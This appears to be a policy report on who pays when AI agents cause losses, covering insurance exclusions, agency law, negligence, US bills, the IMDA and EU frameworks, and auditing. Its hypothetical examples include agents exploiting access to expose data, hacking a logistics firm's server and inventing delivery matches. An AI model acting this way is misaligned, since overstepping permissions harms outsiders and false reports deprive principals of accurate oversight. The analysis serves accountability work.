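Ordinary cyber insurance usually pays after a security event, such as a break-in. But an agent can cause a loss without one by misusing access that its principal deliberately gave it. In an example from Claims Journal, a company lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one and exposes sensitive data. There may be no outside attacker and no unauthorised access at the start. An accounts agent that pays for missing pallets resembles a break-in even less. Some insurers may conclude that cyber policies don't cover a costly decision by an agent that worked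 as designed.

According to Claims Journal, cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their policies in August, and only some were discussing exclusions. Exclusions had gone further in general liability insurance. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that insurers were increasingly asking US state regulators to let them use. Together, the clauses exclude bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation in advertising when these arise from generative AI. Overpaying a supplier causes a purely financial loss, so these clauses matter less to the accounts agent than changes to errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through those policies too.

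Many other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that this omission could lead to disputed claims. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally says that most companies haven't bought AI policies and that many have lost cover without knowing it. Her company sells evidence to insurers that want to price these risks, so she has a financial interest in the problem, but the other reports are consistent with her account.

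### Why agents are hard to insure

Insurance can undo the deterrence that a bond creates. If the operator stands to lose 500 for cheating but its insurance covers the 500, it has no financial reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, can restore the incentive if it is at least g/q. Insurance can also lead to adverse selection, where an insurer charges everyone the same premium, careless operators find it cheap and careful ones may leave, as in the market for lemons.

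*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers can manage both problems by assessing agents technically and helping to prevent losses. Car insurers set a precedent by supporting an institute whose ratings led manufacturers to change their designs. Largely because of those changes, the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) explores how insurers could use agents' traces to estimate losses, which might let them base an operator's premium on its agent's actual behaviour.

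Losses are harder to insure when many companies use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing 50,000 in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims and will almost never get more than 25. But if all 1,000 use the same model and a faulty update makes it pay credit notes as if they were invoices, the insurer could owe 50 million at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns of such losses because a few developers supply most of the models. It still says that cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry shares incident data and agrees on standards.

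## Who answers for the agent in law and standards

Suppose the accounts agent paid the packaging supplier for 40 pallets although the delivery record showed 31. The agent stayed within its permissions, but the company overpaid by 900. The company can ask the supplier for a refund, since most legal systems let people recover money they paid by mistake. If the supplier is bankrupt, the company has to seek the money from the operator that ran the agent or the developer that built the model. An insurer or a bond may cover the loss sooner, but who is liable for it still depends on the law.

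### Why the agent cannot answer for itself

A human bookkeeper who caused this loss might be personally liable, but according to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US common law, software can't be. The Restatement briefly states that "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt calls this the apparent consensus, but notes that the Restatement adds "at present" and cites only one article in support. Kolt draws on the law of human agents for ideas about AI agents, but doesn't argue that it already applies to them.

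Besides staying within their authority, human agents must interpret unclear instructions reasonably, tell the principal facts the principal would want to know, keep accounts, and put the principal's interests first. A bookkeeper who paid only registered suppliers but invented delivery matches would break several of these duties. A gate enforces something like the duty to stay within one's authority, but little else.

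The law of human agents relies on facts about people. What an agent knew or should have known matters, but researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model "knows". The law also relies on penalties, which deter people who want to keep their money. Kolt points out that AI agents often fail through lack of competence, which a penalty would not fix. Developers could build an agent that cared about its own money, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, warns that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to solve.

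A principal could also use agency law to avoid liability, because it is generally not liable for acts outside the authority it gave the agent or appeared to give it. Suppose the accounts agent breaks into a logistics firm's server to get a missing delivery record. The company using the agent could say it never authorised a break-in, which would leave the logistics firm with a claim against a piece of software. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman makes this objection, and it is a good reason to keep treating agents as tools. Even then, the logistics firm would have to establish which person or company was at fault.

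In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's rules did not allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars. The chatbot was permitted to answer questions, so the airline was liable for a permitted action that the chatbot did badly.

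Kolt also discusses subagents. A human agent normally needs the principal's consent to delegate work to a subagent, except in an emergency, and remains responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. AI agents can create subagents in seconds, and nobody has settled which of these rules should apply to them. The company can settle this in its contract by making the operator responsible for every subagent and outside model it uses.

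### What contract, negligence and product liability cover

Contract law deals with bad work most directly, because the two sides can define it themselves. The operator might promise that every payment will match the delivery record on quantity and the order on price, and agree to refund any difference. If the operator promises only to provide the service, courts in common-law countries usually expect reasonable care and skill. That is weaker than a promise of correct results, because an operator can take care and still deliver a ledger with five mistakes.

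The contract may also cap what the company can recover. If an operator charged 200 a month and limited its liability to twelve months of fees, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms generally did, the company could recover at most 2,400, even if the wrong payments came to 30,000. A contract also gives no rights to outsiders, such as the logistics firm with the hacked server.

Negligence law can protect outsiders. A party is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and this causes harm to somebody it had a duty to protect. In a US case about a barge in 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

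B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss it would prevent, and L is the size of that loss. Suppose an operator could spend 200 on code that compares quantities, and this would lower the chance of 30,000 in wrong payments from 5% to 1%. The code would prevent an average loss of 1,200, so it is negligent to leave it out.

The formula covers bad work as well as forbidden acts, but many US courts refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between parties that could have dealt with the risk in a contract. Claims over false statements, such as the one against Air Canada, are a partial exception. The company's 900 is a purely financial loss, so the company would be safer relying on the contract.

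Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents define who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. Both the developer and the user shape what a model does, which makes it harder to assign fault. The accounts agent also has an operator between the developer and the user.

A claimant in a product liability case doesn't always have to prove carelessness, but does have to show that the product was defective. Product liability mainly covers injury and damage to other property. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, so a company that overpaid a supplier would need another legal basis for its claim.

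The fact that a policy permitted the agent's actions is a poor defence under all of these rules. An operator can't defeat a claim over false delivery matches just by proving that each tool call complied with the policy, though the gate's log may help the operator show that it took care.

### Whom the US proposals would make liable

Several proposals in the United States would make it easier to hold AI companies liable, but as of early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of the three main bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare these three in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, the strongest. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports on a narrower bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would apply product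 liability to AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a strict liability law for states to adopt.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Would it cover the missing pallets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers | Unintended actions by their models against third parties | Probably not |
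| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators | Hacking by agents | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers | Defective design, failure to warn, broken warranties, unreasonably dangerous products | Possibly |
| Strict liability model bill | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm | No |

The words "third parties" matter most in the SAFE AI Act draft. If the accounts agent breaks into the logistics firm's server, that firm is a third party and the developer could be liable. If the agent overpays a supplier, the loss falls on the agent's user, who would probably have to rely on its contract. The word "unintended" could also cause disputes. If an operator told its agent to get the delivery record "by any means", the developer could then argue that the operator had intended the break-in.

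Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act also focuses on third parties, and would make it easier for them to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This focus makes sense because third parties, unlike customers, can't negotiate terms with developers. But it leaves defective work mostly to contracts, where a small company may have little bargaining power against a large developer.

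The AI LEAD Act comes closest to covering bad work because it includes express warranties, which are specific promises about a product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary says the bill covers harm to businesses as well as consumers. If a developer advertised that its model matches 99% of invoices correctly and the true figure was 90%, a customer could argue that the developer had broken a warranty, though a developer could avoid this risk by promising less.

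Under the model bill on strict liability, which applies only to catastrophes, a victim would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The bill would also void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's losses, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Without that clause, a developer could require every operator to reimburse it, shifting the cost of an accident to firms that can't change the model. The Future of Life Institute has a separate model bill on product liability, which would let courts divide responsibility among developers, distributors and deployers according to what each contributed. Courts would consider human control mechanisms, safety protocols and testing before release when deciding whether a model was defective.

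State law matters here because state courts and legislatures make most US liability law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September Senate draft that would have created a duty of care for AI firms but overridden state AI laws. By contrast, none of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws.

### What the official frameworks ask for

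Courts usually rule after a loss has occurred, whereas official frameworks describe what a careful organisation does to prevent one. Most of these frameworks call for more than a list of forbidden actions.

Singapore's guidance is the most specific to agents. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, published version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. The framework distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how much it decides for itself when pursuing a goal. The accounts agent could have a small action-space, with only one payment tool and a supplier register, but high autonomy because it decides which invoices match.

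The framework then describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes and may audit the work later. At the level closest to the accounts agent's setup, a person approves only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. IMDA concedes that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. It therefore recommends checking the overseers too, for instance by monitoring how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. Response times would reveal, for example, an accountant who approved 400 payments in 20 minutes, an average of three seconds each.

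IMDA's framework also recommends testing agents before deployment for both policy adherence and execution accuracy, so it covers work that an agent does badly without breaking a policy. The framework is guidance and sets no penalty for organisations that ignore it, but a court might treat widely accepted guidance as evidence of what reasonable care requires.

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that provide or deploy them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. People must be able to oversee a system while it runs, understand its limits and stop it. The Act also covers the quality of results, since it requires an appropriate level of accuracy.

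Matching invoices is not on the list of high-risk uses, so a company could probably run its accounts agent without these duties. The duties could apply if the same agent started assessing job applicants for the finance team. The EU AI Act originally applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, and guides from early 2026 may still give that date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company should check the current legal text for the date.

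Kolt doubts that human oversight can do all it is meant to do under such laws, and quotes Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the difficulty of having people monitor systems designed to outperform them. Other AI agents could help with the monitoring, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch.

In the United States, NIST's work on agents began with security. In early 2026, it asked for public comments on how to secure agents and published a concept paper on how organisations could identify and authorise them. Those documents gather ideas for future standards and impose no duties. Better ways to identify and authorise agents would help establish which agent made a payment and on whose behalf, but they would not show whether the payment was right.

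Australia's August 2026 report warns about failures between different firms' agents, which no single organisation can easily prevent. For example, a supplier's agent might send a corrected invoice in a format that the customer's accounts agent treats as a second bill. The customer could then pay twice even if both firms had reasonable controls. A court would have to decide whether either firm should have tested its agent against the other's.

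### Who sets the test and who pays the auditor

A company can't inspect every operator it might hire, so it may rely on a certificate. Its value depends first on what the auditor tested. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, means that an organisation has a system for managing AI, with assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. An operator could hold that certificate and still run an agent that misreads delivery records.

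The US bills on frontier AI involve a different kind of test, mainly for danger, so a model could pass and still be poor at accounting. The SAFE AI Act draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government safety standards. The other two main bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September that the government should set the standards and that independent audits should be mandatory. They argue that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House task force on advanced AI has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This is a step in the direction the letter urged,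 but it still lets developers choose their auditors.

Anthropic's draft bill deals with part of this conflict. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours. But an evaluator who fails a lab's model could still lose future work if the lab can hire someone else for the next audit.

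Evidence from another industry suggests that changing who hires and pays the auditor can help. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For one group of plants, auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund, and subject to random rechecks of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing who pays.

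An operator who can choose its auditors can also hire several and publish only the best result. If a careless agent has a 20% chance of passing one auditor's test, hiring three auditors raises its chance of getting a certificate to about 49% (1 − 0.8³). A public register of all audits, including failed and abandoned ones, would make this harder.

Even an honest certificate gives limited assurance about an agent's next job. If an auditor gives the accounts agent 300 randomly chosen invoices and finds no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because an agent that got 1% of invoices wrong would pass this test about 5% of the time (0.99^300). An error rate just below 1% would still mean almost ten errors on average in the company's 1,000 invoices. This limit applies only if the company's invoices resemble the test set and the operator hasn't changed the model,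 the instructions or the tools. A useful certificate would therefore identify the exact version, describe the test cases, give the number of errors, and expire when the operator makes a significant change.

### The case for liability and the case for prescribed controls

Supporters of liability argue that developers and operators know their systems best. If they have to pay for harm, including harm that no regulator anticipated, they can look for the cheapest way to prevent it. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks have argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Courts can also hold companies liable for bad work without a definition of every possible mistake, since they can examine what happened in one particular reconciliation.

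Liability works only if somebody notices the harm, proves who caused it, and finds a defendant who can pay. A company that never counts its pallets won't know that nine are missing, so it won't sue. Liability also gives operators too little reason to prevent large losses, because they can't lose more than they own. Suppose an operator with 200,000 in assets could cause a loss of 2 million, and a precaution costing 5,000 would lower the chance of that loss by one percentage point. The precaution would prevent an average loss of 20,000 but save the operator only 2,000, so an operator that cares only about its own costs will skip it. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap if the insurer based its premium on the operator's precautions.

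Prescribed controls don't depend on a lawsuit. A rule that every payment agent must have a gate, a log and human approval for large amounts would apply before the first payment, and an inspector could check compliance before anyone was harmed. This matters most for harm that money can't put right. Prescribed controls also give careful firms some certainty about what they have to do.

A regulator can require only what it can describe, and an operator can meet every requirement even if its gate checks the wrong limit and its accountant approves without reading. Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, though the power to order emergency halts would come almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026)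 describes the proposal as built to adapt as the technology changes and as a minimum that states could exceed.

The two approaches can support each other, because required logs and audits produce evidence needed in a lawsuit. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, makes this point in a report on AI accountability and adds that the same information can help a defendant show it followed a sound process. In the missing pallets example, a document server log could show whether the agent opened the delivery record before reporting a match.

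They can also undermine each other if compliance brings immunity. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill described by VentureBeat (2025), would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they disclosed information about their models. Such a safe harbour encourages disclosure, but a protected firm has less reason to take any precaution the law doesn't list. A court could instead treat compliance as evidence of care without making it a complete defence. An operator with a working gate and a full log would then have a stronger case than one without them, but it could still owe the company 900 if it had left out a simple comparison of two numbers.
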